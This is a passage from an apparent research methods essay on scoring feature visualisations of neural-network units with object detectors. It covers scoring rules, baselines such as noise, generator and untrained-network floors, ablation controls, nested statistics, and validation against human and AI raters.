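| A | 0.82 | 0.82 | Yes | 0.49 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.50 | No | At most 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | 0 |

The maximum ranks the images A, C, B, while the sum ranks them B, A, C. The sum also depends on the detector's threshold. If the software first discards boxes scoring below 0.5, B loses all five of its boxes, so its sum falls from 1.50 to 0 and it drops from first place to last.

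B could be an image of scattered fragments, like the pieces of pepper in the bell pepper visualisations, or a texture that triggers many weak false detections. Both would have a high sum. The sum also counts duplicates if the researcher computes it before non-maximal suppression. Limberg and colleagues found that up to four output positions can respond to one object with high confidence, though usually only one or two do. With 10,647 boxes, an average background score of 0.001 would add more than 10 to the sum, outweighing any real object's score. The sum is a poor choice unless the number of objects is of interest.

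The maximum avoids these problems but depends on a single box, and a detector that proposes more boxes has more chances of a false alarm. Suppose each box had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The original YOLO, with 98 boxes, would then produce at least one in about 1 per cent of images, and YOLOv4 in about two thirds. Real boxes overlap and are far from independent, so the actual gap would be smaller, but maxima from different detectors are still not comparable.

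The share of images scoring above a threshold is easy to explain, but it discards information. An ablation that lowered every image's score from 0.95 to 0.55 would leave the share at $\tau = 0.5$ unchanged, while one that lowered every score from 0.52 to 0.48 would reduce it from 100 per cent to zero. Reporting the share at several thresholds largely solves this problem.

The target-class score for C is 0 because COCO has no fish class. Even a perfect image of a goldfish would score 0, so the score carries no information about the image. Researchers should treat such classes as missing and leave them out of the average in every condition.

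The best rule depends on the claim being tested. Highest objectness suits the claim that an image contains some object. If an ablation replaced a dog with an equally clear bird, highest objectness would stay about the same, but the target-class score would fall. For the claim that positive weights carry objects, I expect the two scores to agree on dogs and birds. If ablating those weights lowered only the target-class score, they would seem to determine which object appears rather than whether one does.

 

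### Other automatic judges

A second classifier, trained separately from the target network, avoids the mismatch of class lists because it can use ImageNet's 1,000 classes directly, so it can score a visualisation of a goldfish, for example. But a standard classifier spreads its probability over the classes it knows and has no option for "nothing here", so it can confidently label a texture or noise as an object.

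Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used classifiers in this way. Their method, MACO, is the magnitude-constrained optimisation that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. They compared it with two older methods on 500 visualisations per method, using three metrics:

- Plausibility measures how far a visualisation lies from real ImageNet photographs of its class, based on activations in a network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
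- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of visualisations with a set of photographs. Lower is better.
- Transferability is the accuracy of six other classifiers at naming the class that the visualisation was made for.

FID summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its activations in a classifier called Inception v3. With $v$ for visualisations and $r$ for real photographs,

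$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left( \Sigma_v + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_r)^{1/2} \right)$$

It gives one number per set, so it cannot show which images lost their object, and it is unreliable for small sets such as 20 images of one unit.

Transferability is the closest of the three to a detector score, and it depends heavily on the judge. When MACO images were made from one vision transformer, MobileNet classified 48 per cent of them correctly and ConvNext 84 per cent. With MobileNet as judge, the older method of Olah and colleagues scored 37 per cent, only 11 points below MACO. MACO still scored higher in all 18 combinations of target network and judge. Changing the judge changed the scores but not the order of the methods, so it makes sense to run more than one judge and to trust the order more than the scores themselves.

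Fel and colleagues left out methods that use an image generator, because a generator improves the scores whatever the target network has learned. The same objection applies to detector scores for BigGAN images, though it is less serious when both conditions use the same generator. Fel and colleagues also restricted their metrics to output units, since a unit in a middle layer has no class to compare with, but objectness can be used for units in any layer.

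They caution that a realistic image need not explain the network well. When they removed random cropping and noise from their procedure, the output unit's activation rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less natural, with FID worsening from 208.1 to 324.5. A detector score could also fall because an image looks less natural, even if the image still shows what the unit responds to.

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel instead of drawing boxes. The natural score is the share of the image that an object covers, which suits irregular or scattered shapes better than a box. Some segmentation networks also have classes for sky, grass and other background. These would be particularly useful for the claim about positive and negative weights, because they could show whether the background changed as well, while a detector can only show that the object has gone. A segmentation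 network would still be limited to a fixed list of classes.

### Settings to fix and report

With three detectors, three input sizes, three thresholds and four rules, a researcher has 108 ways to score the same images. Even if an ablation had no effect, about five of these would be expected to show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. A researcher who chooses the settings after seeing the results can easily pick one of those five, even unintentionally. It is safer to choose the settings on a small set of trial images, write them down, and leave those images out of the main comparison.

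A report should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the score from the same images:

- the detector's name, version and weights file, and the library that ran it
- the training data and class list
- the output used: objectness, class confidence or their product
- the input size, the method of resizing and any padding
- the confidence threshold, the overlap threshold for non-maximal suppression and any limit on the number of boxes
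- the scoring rule, and the score given to an image with no boxes
- for a target-class score, the table that matches ImageNet classes to detector classes, with the unmatched classes listed
- for an open-vocabulary detector, the exact text of every prompt.

Publishing the raw boxes along with the images would let readers apply a different rule. For 2,000 images with 100 boxes each, this would be a small file of 200,000 rows.

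## Baselines: what the score must be compared with

Suppose a network's feature visualisations have an average objectness score of 0.60. Most of them may show a clear object, or the detector may give 0.60 to almost any colourful picture. To find out which, a researcher has to score other images.

A score that looks like strong evidence of meaningful features can mean very little if random features score almost as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into separate features, against versions in which the features' directions or activation patterns were random. The fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 on a test of causal editing, while the random versions scored 0.87 and 0.73.

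A detector score should be compared with a floor, the score of images without objects, and a ceiling, the score of images with them. *BrainBits* (2024), a study of methods that reconstruct pictures from brain recordings, proposes the same two comparisons for that field. Its floor was far higher than most people would expect, and its ceiling was surprisingly low on some metrics. Most earlier work had not reported a floor.

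### Photographs as the ceiling

Photographs of the same classes, resized and scored in the same way as the visualisations, can serve as a ceiling. Comparing the two helps show whether a visualisation scores low because the detector is bad at finding that kind of object. If photographs of goldfish score 0.15 and a goldfish visualisation scores 0.12 (invented figures), the visualisation does nearly as well as a photograph.

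Photographs don't set a strict upper limit on the score. A visualisation may show one large object on a plain background, and a detector could score that above a photograph of a small, half-hidden animal.

The generator may also be unable to draw the object, regardless of what the unit responds to. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, describes a recovery check for this. The researcher gives the generator the true features of a photograph and checks whether it reproduces the photograph. This is easy with DeePSim because its codes are activations of a CaffeNet layer. The researcher passes a photograph through CaffeNet, feeds the resulting 4,096 numbers to the generator and scores the output image. If dog photographs score 0.85 and their DeePSim versions score 0.65 (these figures are also invented), a dog visualisation that scores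 0.60 is close to the best that can be expected from this generator.

For BigGAN, a researcher has to search for the code that best reproduces each photograph. Wang and Ponce found that DeePSim reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to return object-like images regardless of the photograph. They cite the original YOLO paper at this point, but the main text gives no detector scores. The same check would be worth running on photographs without objects, such as an empty meadow. If the detector finds an animal in the output but none in the photograph, the generator added it.

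### Noise, scrambled photographs and textures

Pixel noise is the easiest floor to make. It checks for a faulty set-up, such as a wrong input scale that makes the detector detect objects in every image. Researchers should measure this floor rather than assume it is zero. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied the filler that researchers use to blank out parts of a picture, such as noise, a constant colour or shuffled pixels. Given whole images of filler, a classifier confidently predicted a class for most kinds. A detector may do better, because it can return no box.

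A low score on noise is weak evidence that the detector responds to objects, because noise looks so unlike a photograph. Wang and Ponce used FID to measure how far several kinds of image were from ImageNet photographs, with lower values meaning closer. White noise had an FID of about 416, pink noise (which has more power at low frequencies) 380, DeePSim images 197 and BigGAN images 10. A detector might find no objects in noise but still report them in any image with smooth shapes and natural colours.

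Phase-scrambled photographs are a stricter baseline. Scrambling keeps the strength of each wave in the photograph, as MACO does, but randomises the phases, which moves the waves' peaks to random places. The result has the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail but no recognisable shapes, so comparing scores with it tests whether the detector responds to frequency content alone. This matters for the signed-weights study, where removing positive weights disrupted low frequencies as well as objects. Researchers could also scramble the visualisations made before and after ablation. If the two scrambled sets still differ in score, part of the original difference comes from the frequencies.

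Texture baselines keep more of the object. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) used two such controls for faces. One was scrambled faces, with small patches moved around. The other was "texforms", which keep the local texture statistics but lose the overall form. The equivalent for a dog visualisation would be an image full of fur with no dog. If that image scores as high as the visualisation, the detector is responding to fur.

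Picard and colleagues found that filler which removed more information also made the image less like the model's training data. They solved this by using a feature visualisation procedure to make an image that leaves every feature in the network's second-to-last layer at zero. Floors for visualisations involve the same trade-off, since noise contains no objects but looks nothing like a visualisation. An image like theirs could serve as a floor. It goes through the same procedure as the real visualisations but represents no feature, so any object in it must come from the procedure.

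### Random images from the same generator

A generator trained on photographs of objects can produce visualisations containing objects that have nothing to do with the unit. Scoring random outputs of the same generator measures how often this happens. If they score as high as the visualisations, the detector gives no evidence that the unit contributed anything.

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity already know this problem. Shirakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, attribute the plausible look of some reconstructions to the diffusion model that generates them, and warn that the images do not accurately reflect what the person saw. According to the review *Seeing Without Seeing*, the output approaches the generator's typical image for the class as it depends less on the brain signal. The review also mentions that researchers obtained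 convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result.

Reporting only the best of several visualisations would inflate the detector score. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of a generator's random images contain a clear object, the chance that a set of 20 includes at least one such image is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. A researcher who reports the best of 20 visualisations must therefore compare it with the best of 20 random images.

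An ablation could have a similar effect to a weak brain signal. If it makes the unit's responses to different images more alike, the search has less to guide it, and its images may become more like those the generator usually makes.

There are several ways to draw random images, and they give different floors. The first images of a search are convenient but may be too simple. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues measured complexity as the share of an image's wave components needed to rebuild it. The first DeePSim images in their searches had a median of 0.033, and the final images, after guidance from a monkey's neurons, about 0.16. They therefore made two better-matched controls:

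- Shuffled codes. They took the code of a final image and put its 4,096 numbers in random order, which preserves the code's length as a vector. These images had a complexity of about 0.22.
- Random drift. They ran the usual search but rewarded closeness to a shuffled code in place of a neuron's firing, until the codes were as long as the target. These images came to about 0.20.

Rose and colleagues then labelled the guided and shuffled images with a segmentation network trained on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels backgrounds. Their comparison is the closest published precedent for a detector score with a generator floor. For both monkeys, animals were more common in the guided images. The shuffled images were more often labelled as plants, which they call the generator's null category. COCO's 80 object classes include potted plants, so a detector might well find objects in random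 DeePSim images too.

Random drift is probably the better floor for a visualisation, because it repeats the whole search and leaves out only the unit. For BigGAN, researchers must also choose how to sample the part of the code that sets the class. Wang and Ponce got an FID of 10 with the codes of real ImageNet classes and 44 with random class codes. Real class codes give well-formed objects and probably a higher floor. Random class codes are closer to a search that can move between classes.

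### The same neurons with two generators

Wang and Ponce's comparison of visualisations from BigGAN and DeePSim shows how much of an image can depend on the generator. They recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior part of the inferotemporal cortex (PIT) in monkeys. At each recording site they ran two searches in parallel, one with each generator, and each search started from 30 images. The monkey saw images from the two searches in mixed order, each for a tenth of a second, so changes in its attention or in the recording affected both searches alike. They kept 154 of the 170 pairs of searches after discarding unstable and short sessions.

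A search counted as successful if the site fired significantly more in two consecutive blocks of images than in the first two blocks, at $p < 0.01$.

| Area | Successful BigGAN searches | Successful DeePSim searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| V4 | 20 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| PIT | 65 of 106 | 67 of 106 |

In V1, a detector would probably have scored the final BigGAN images highly even though none of the BigGAN searches raised the firing rate, because BigGAN produces objects by default. In PIT, the final images from the two generators excited the neurons to a similar degree ($p = 0.16$ for the difference), as they did at the site that produced the bird-like creature and the curved surface.

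Wang and Ponce also ran both searches on units in artificial networks, ten times per unit with each generator. DeePSim images reached higher activations in every layer, including the final classification layer. A high detector score for a BigGAN image of a "dog" unit is therefore not evidence that the unit prefers complete dogs to dog-like textures.

The reason DeePSim did better is less clear. Wang and Ponce attribute the result to a known bias of such networks towards texture. BigGAN may also be harder to steer. Wang and Ponce reject this explanation for the neurons because it predicts an advantage for DeePSim in every area, and PIT showed none. But DeePSim did have an advantage in every layer of the artificial networks, so the objection doesn't apply there. The generators differ in architecture, training objective and the features they represent, and the study did not separate these factors.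 Detector scores should therefore be measured with both generators, each with its own floor, because an effect that appears with only one of them may depend on the generator.

### An untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so comparing the score with that of its visualisations can rule out the explanation that the architecture, the generator and the search alone produce the objects.

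Visualisations of units in an untrained network sometimes look like real objects. Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and looked for units in its last convolutional layer that responded more to faces than to other objects. On average they found about 250 among the layer's 43,264 units. They visualised these units with XDream, using a generator trained on ImageNet, and got face-like images. Units that preferred flowers produced flower-like images. A second method used no generator. It started from bright and dark blobs and repeatedly added them up, weighted by the unit's response. This also gave face-like patterns, so the generator wasn't the only cause.

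Baek and colleagues chose these units because they responded to faces. A random sample of units would probably have produced fewer faces, so researchers have to select units the same way in both the trained and untrained networks. This is awkward for output units, because the "bell pepper" output of an untrained network has no connection with peppers. One solution is to pick, for each class, the untrained unit that best separates photographs of that class from the rest.

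*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem in transformers. Features from models with random weights had interpretability scores surprisingly close to those of features from fully trained models.

### Comparisons for an ablation

The most basic baseline for an ablation is the score of the intact network's visualisations. Without it, a low score could mean that the unit's images never contained an object. It helps to generate the intact set twice from different random starting points, because the difference between the two scores indicates how much the score varies when the network has not changed.

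A drop from the intact score doesn't show that the sign of the removed weights mattered, because removing any weights of the same size might do as much damage. To test this, researchers can remove randomly chosen weights of equal magnitude, ignoring their sign. It is better to match the size of each weight than only the total, because the signed-weights study reportedly removed the largest weights first, and a random draw would need many more small weights to reach the same total. If the ablation removed positive weights of 5 and 3, the control removes one weight with an absolute value close to 5 and another close to 3, each with an even chance of being positive or negative.

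If sign is irrelevant, the control should lower the score about as much as removing positive weights does. If positive weights matter more, it should lower the score less, since only about half of the weights it removes are positive. With $K$ random draws, of which $b$ lower the average score at least as much as the real ablation, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{K + 1}$$

Nineteen draws are the fewest that can give $p = 0.05$. With 100 units and 20 images per unit, this would take 38,000 new searches, so only a pilot with fewer units may be feasible. Weights of equal size can also have unequal effects, because a large weight has little effect when its input is almost always inactive. Multiplying each weight by its input's average activation on photographs gives a fairer match.

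The last comparison concerns the activation the search reached. Removing positive weights lowers this activation, and a search that stays at a low activation may leave an unfinished image. Rose and colleagues noticed that images from unsuccessful searches looked more chaotic and texture-like than those from successful ones. A detector might give such images low scores for that reason alone.

To check whether low activation explains the ablated network's lower score, researchers can save the images from every generation of the intact search and select those whose activation matches the final level of the ablated search. Suppose the intact search ends at an activation of 40 and the ablated one at 15 (invented figures). If the intact search's images at 15 score 0.50 and the ablated network's final images score 0.25, low activation cannot explain the whole drop. The match is imperfect because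 15 may be near the maximum for the ablated unit but is an early stage for the intact one. A second comparison could match images by their activation as a percentage of the maximum reached in their own search.

### How much of the object signal remains

With a floor $F$, the intact score $S_0$ and the score after ablation $S_a$, the share of the object signal that remains is

$$R = \frac{S_a - F}{S_0 - F}$$

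Take an invented study in which the intact network's images score 0.60, those made without positive weights 0.25 and those made without negative weights 0.55. Random images from the same generator score 0.20 and pixel noise scores 0.02. With the generator floor, removing positive weights leaves

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.20}{0.60 - 0.20} = 0.125$$

or about 13 per cent of the signal. With the noise floor, it leaves $0.23 / 0.58$, or 40 per cent.

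| Floor | Signal left without positive weights | Signal left without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random generator images (0.20) | 13% | 88% |
| Pixel noise (0.02) | 40% | 91% |

The choice of floor triples one result and barely changes the other. With the noise floor, the 0.18 difference between the two floors counts as object signal, even though the generator produces it with no unit guiding it. The generator floor is therefore the right one for a claim about the unit. The noise floor is still useful for checking the detector.

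Changing the floor can reverse the order of results from different generators, but not the order of two ablations that share a floor. Suppose BigGAN images fall from 0.90 to 0.72 after the same removal of positive weights, and random BigGAN images score 0.70. The drop of 0.18 is about half the 0.35 in the first example, but only 10 per cent of the signal remains. Picard and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they ranked more than 15 methods for finding the important pixels in a photograph. They replaced the pixels that each method had marked and measured how far the classifier's output fell. The ranking depended heavily on what they used as the replacement.

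The formula is unstable when the intact score is close to the floor, as it may be for a goldfish. One such unit can produce a value of 500 or −300 per cent and distort an average of percentages. It is safer to average the scores over all units first and then calculate $R$ once. Dropping the low-scoring units causes another problem, because some of the remaining units will have scored high by luck and their scores will tend to fall after any ablation. Using ten intact images to select the units and the other ten to score them avoids this.

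A percentage also doesn't show how large the signal was. If $S_0$ is 0.22 and $F$ is 0.20, losing 87 per cent of the signal lowers the score by less than 0.02. Reports should therefore give the raw scores and the floor next to $R$.

### Counting units and not images

The 20 images that the signed-weights study reportedly made for each of 100 units are not independent. In statistical terms they are nested within units. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two images of the same unit, $U$ the number of units and $m$ the number of images per unit, the average score is about as precise as it would be with

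$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{U m}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent images. With $\rho = 0.5$, an invented value, this is 190. Doubling the images per unit raises it only to 195, while doubling the number of units raises it to 381.

*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* compared guided and shuffled images by pooling seven or more per experiment, at least 948 in each set, and testing them as if they were independent. For the animal label, the test statistic was 46.9 in one monkey and 17.3 in the other. If the correlation $\rho$ between images from the same experiment were 0.5, a rough correction would divide both by 4. The first result would still be significant at the study's threshold of about 0.002, but the second, with $p$ around 0.04, would not. The agreement between the two monkeys is perhaps better evidence than either p-value.

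Units also differ greatly from each other. A dog unit might fall from 0.85 to 0.50 after an ablation and a bell pepper unit from 0.30 to 0.05 (invented figures). If the scores are pooled, this variation between units can hide the effect, but within each unit the fall is plain. The analysis should therefore pair the conditions by unit. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can do this and respect the nesting at the same time:

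1. Average the scores of each unit's images in each condition.
2. Draw 100 units at random with replacement, keeping all the conditions of a unit together.
3. Draw a new sample of the floor images as well, since the floor is also an estimate.
4. Calculate $R$, or the difference between two conditions, from the averages of this sample.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

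The interval applies to the units of one network, which share the same training. To make a claim about networks in general, researchers need several networks and should resample the networks as well as the units.

Wang and Ponce followed the same principle with neurons. They averaged repeated measurements and compared the two generators with paired tests. However, their sessions were not all independent, because they recorded from 51 of their 87 electrode sites once but returned to the others, in one case nine times. A bootstrap should therefore resample sites and keep all the sessions from a site together.

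The choice of threshold can change the size of an effect, as in Wang and Ponce's success rates. At $p < 0.01$, 55.2 per cent of BigGAN searches and 74.0 per cent of DeePSim searches succeeded, a gap of almost 19 percentage points. At $p < 0.05$, the rates were 67.5 and 75.3 per cent, a gap of about 8 points. For detector scores, researchers can plot the share of images that score above each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, with one curve per condition and one for the floor. They should fix the threshold for the main test and the other settings in advance.

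## Testing the score against human judgement

Baselines can show that a score depends on the unit, but not that people would see an object in the images. Researchers have to check that by showing people some of the images. If people label a few hundred images per condition, researchers can estimate how often the detector is wrong and correct its results for the remaining images.

### Designing the study

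A validation study has five steps:

1. Draw images from every condition: the intact network, each ablation, the generator's random images and photographs. Within each condition, include low scores as well as high ones, because high-scoring images can't reveal objects that the detector missed.
2. Remove anything that identifies the condition, and mix the images in random order.
3. Ask people whether they see an object and, if so, what it is.
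4. Measure how well people agree with one another.
5. Take the majority answer as the truth and calculate the detector's error rates separately for each condition.

*Semantically Invariant Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2018 paper that scored generated images with YOLO, also asked 80 people, "Can you identify any one object in the image?" This wording would suit feature visualisations too, as long as people know what counts as an object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, trained their participants with examples that shared only a colour, shape or texture, for which the right answer was "no". They also asked for simple names, such as "fish" for a goldfish, which are easier to compare with a detector's class list.

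Someone who has just seen a clear bell pepper will find it more easily in a damaged version of the same image, so each person should see a given unit in only one condition. When Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared visualisation methods in *VITAL*, they divided the images into three sets so that each participant saw a class drawn by only one method.

Some online participants answer carelessly. For *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks and finished in a normal time. In a test of the detector score, clear photographs and pure noise would make good attention checks. Their pilot also showed that testing more features stabilised the results more than repeating trials on the same features, so when testing the detector score it is also better to add units than images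 per unit.

### How well people agree

The percentage of images on which two people agree can be high simply because both nearly always say "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people agree on 88 per cent of images and each says "yes" to 80 per cent of them. Then $p_e = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and kappa is about 0.63. If each said "yes" to half the images, the same 88 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two people.

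*DefaultShift* (2026), which audits the colours and backgrounds in images from fast text-to-image models, includes a small comparison with human judgement. Fifteen people labelled 300 images from three sources, with three judgements per image. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 for colour and 0.64 for background. The automatic colour labels matched the majority in 91.2 per cent of clear cases, which made up 87 per cent of the total. Counting the other 13 per cent as errors lowered the accuracy to 79.3 per cent.

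People will probably answer "unclear" more often for feature visualisations than for ordinary generated images, so researchers should decide beforehand how to count those answers. If the claim is that people can recognise an object, "unclear" is closer to "no" than to "yes".

### Sensitivity and specificity for each condition

Sensitivity is the share of images in which people see an object that the detector scores above its threshold. Specificity is the share of images in which people see no object that it scores below the threshold. The names people give the objects can also be compared with the detector's classes. If people see a fish and the detector reports a bird, the objectness score is right but the class is wrong.

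Sampling across the score range can bias the estimates of sensitivity and specificity if some scores are sampled more heavily than others. For example, in a hypothetical condition with 2,000 images, 800 score above the threshold and 1,200 below. People label 100 from each group and see an object in 90 of the high-scoring images and 40 of the low-scoring ones. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 90/130, or 0.69. But each labelled image represents 8 images in the high group and 12 in the low group. Scaling up gives 720 images with objects above the threshold and 480 below it, so the sensitivity is 720/1,200, or 0.60. The same adjustment raises the specificity from 0.86 to 0.90.

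Comparing error rates between conditions takes many labels. In *DefaultShift*, the colour labels were 93.3 per cent accurate on images from the reference model and 89.5 per cent on images from a faster one. The interval for the difference ran from −4.6 to 12.0 percentage points. It includes zero, so the result doesn't show that the labels were less accurate for the faster model, but it doesn't rule out a gap of 12 points.

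To estimate a difference between two sensitivities near 0.70 to within 10 points, researchers need about 160 images with objects in each condition. If an ablation leaves objects in only a fifth of the images, they must label about 800 randomly chosen images to find that many. Sampling more of the high-scoring images reduces the number they must label, provided the analysis weights them correctly.

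### What people see in feature visualisations

Gale and colleagues ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of how people interpret feature visualisations. They used an image generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and arranged each unit's images in a ten-by-ten panel. Five or six people saw each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

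| AlexNet layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement on the name, for those units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% |

The 71.2 per cent is a share of answers about panels, so it does not measure how many single images showed a recognisable object. A panel may make a faint shape easier to recognise by repeating it, while one clear image among 99 vague ones might not get a "yes". Still, the difference between layers is large, so a detector used on hidden units should find few objects even before any ablation, and the score could then fall only slightly.

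A recognisable image was not a sign that the unit responded selectively to the object shown. Everyone who saw the panel for one convolutional unit said that it contained an object, which participants identified as dogs. The photograph that activated this unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Of the hidden units tested, the one that did best on a strict measure of selectivity scored 8 per cent, meaning that only 8 per cent of the photographs of monarch butterflies activated it more than every photograph of anything else did.

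Newer visualisation methods produce clearer images. Görgün and colleagues introduced VITAL, which adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs. They tested it with 58 volunteers in three tasks: rating how well an image matched a class name, rating how well it matched photographs that activate an inner unit, and naming the image without a hint. They point out that the first task reveals the answer.

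For the naming task, a text encoder measured how close each answer was to the true class. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The similarity score measures whether people named the right class, so someone who saw a clear image of the wrong object would score low.

In a separate study, 42 people chose between options. The table compares their results for ResNet-50 with those of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP had to pick the right class name from ImageNet's 1,000. "Fourier" is the method of Olah and colleagues.

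| Method | People correct, output units | People correct, inner units | CLIP correct, output units |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable | 29.9% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% | 6.7% |

People and CLIP rank the methods in nearly the same order, but their accuracies differ greatly. Choosing between a few options is much easier than choosing between 1,000 names, and the human test covered only four output units. Accuracy above 90 per cent in that test doesn't mean that people would recognise 90 per cent of the images without help.

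Colin and colleagues found a further problem with a related test, in which participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that activated it moderately and carried almost no information, participants should have scored 50 per cent by guessing. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong photograph. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 above the transformer, by 83 per cent to 80, but the transformer ranks higher when the scores are measured from these baselines.

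Their own study avoided the problem by asking people to click where a feature would appear in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in their own words. Participants were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, but it came last in the clicking test and in how well people's descriptions agreed. A validation study should therefore not give more weight to confident answers. Participants saw each visualisation together with nine photographs and heatmaps, so the results don't show how much they understood from the visualisation alone.

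None of these four-figure panels or rating tasks involved an object detector. CLIP is the closest thing to one in the results above. Görgün and colleagues found MACO images easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 12.9 to 1.6 per cent at the larger size. They call their impression subjective and did not test it, but a validation study should look for this kind of disagreement between people and the model.

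### AI raters

Models that answer questions about images can label thousands of them cheaply. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* used two such models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, as raters alongside four people. Each rater saw a grid of four images of a feature, without knowing which method had produced them. The rater then described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The study covered 100 features and three visualisation methods, including its own, EnergyDPS.

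| Method | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77, 1.97, 1.02, 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77, 1.85, 2.24, 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90, 2.31, 3.57, 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, and both AI raters stayed within the human range for every method. But that range is wide, with one person giving MACO almost the lowest possible average and another rating it nearly as high as EnergyDPS. Even among the human raters, the order of MACO and DiffExplainer is uncertain. Averaging the four human scores in the table puts MACO ahead, by 2.02 to 1.79, but the study's summary gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

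These averages also can't show whether a model and a person agreed about any particular feature, because two raters could both average 2.5 while disagreeing about every image. To calculate a detector's sensitivity, researchers need a correct label for each image.

The prompt may also have influenced the answers. It told the models that the four images were related and asked for the concept they shared. A model could indicate that there was none only by giving a score of 1. A validation study's prompt should offer "no object" as an ordinary answer.

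*Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) compared rankings sample by sample. Five experts ranked the outputs of eight image models for 200 samples, and three AI judges assessed the same outputs. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.117 for the GPT judge, 0.083 for Gemini and 0.045 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether an image shows an object is easier and less a matter of taste than ranking images by quality, so AI raters may do better at it. Researchers can test this by having people label a sample from each condition and calculating the AI rater's sensitivity and specificity in the same way as the detector's.

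### Detectors and people on other generated images

More evidence comes from images generated to look like photographs. Feature visualisations often contain scattered fragments, repeated patterns and odd colours, so a detector may well agree with people less often on them than on photograph-like images.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) tested a segmentation network on the units of an image generator trained on living rooms. For each unit, five to nine people described the highlighted parts of the images that activated it most. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The network gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had used. Most of the others differed only in how specific they were, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of people rated the 154 labels, and most raters accepted 149 of them as accurate.

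The network labelled 77 per cent of the units that people could name. The comparison leaves out the 311 units for which people had no consistent word, so we don't know how often the network labelled those. Ablation studies need both figures, because false alarms could hide the loss of an object.

*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2019) used YOLOv3 to measure how often generated images contained a given object. YOLOv3 detected motorcycles more often than knives in every model's images. Detection rates alone can't show whether the models drew knives badly or the detector missed knives that people would have recognised.

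In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) collected human labels on a larger scale. GenEval uses a detector trained on COCO to check whether an image matches its prompt, including the number, colour and position of objects. Five people judged each of 1,200 images, two thirds of them generated and the rest retrieved from the web. GenEval's results matched human judgements 83 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 88 per cent of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval's results matched theirs 91 per cent of the time.

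GenEval agreed with human judgement slightly less than CLIPScore did on prompts that asked for a single object, the task closest to scoring a visualisation. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text and needs no detector. GenEval's detector also did poorly on simple drawings such as clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind, whose boxes it sometimes merged. Feature visualisations often have both properties.

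*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval had matched human judgement well when it was released but was wrong by up to 17.7 per cent for newer image models. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval often misses objects that are clearly visible. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine images that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5's verdicts differed from GenEval's for some images in every category, including all three failures on single-object prompts. This audit relied on an AI rater, and because it covered only failures, it could find missed objects but not false alarms.

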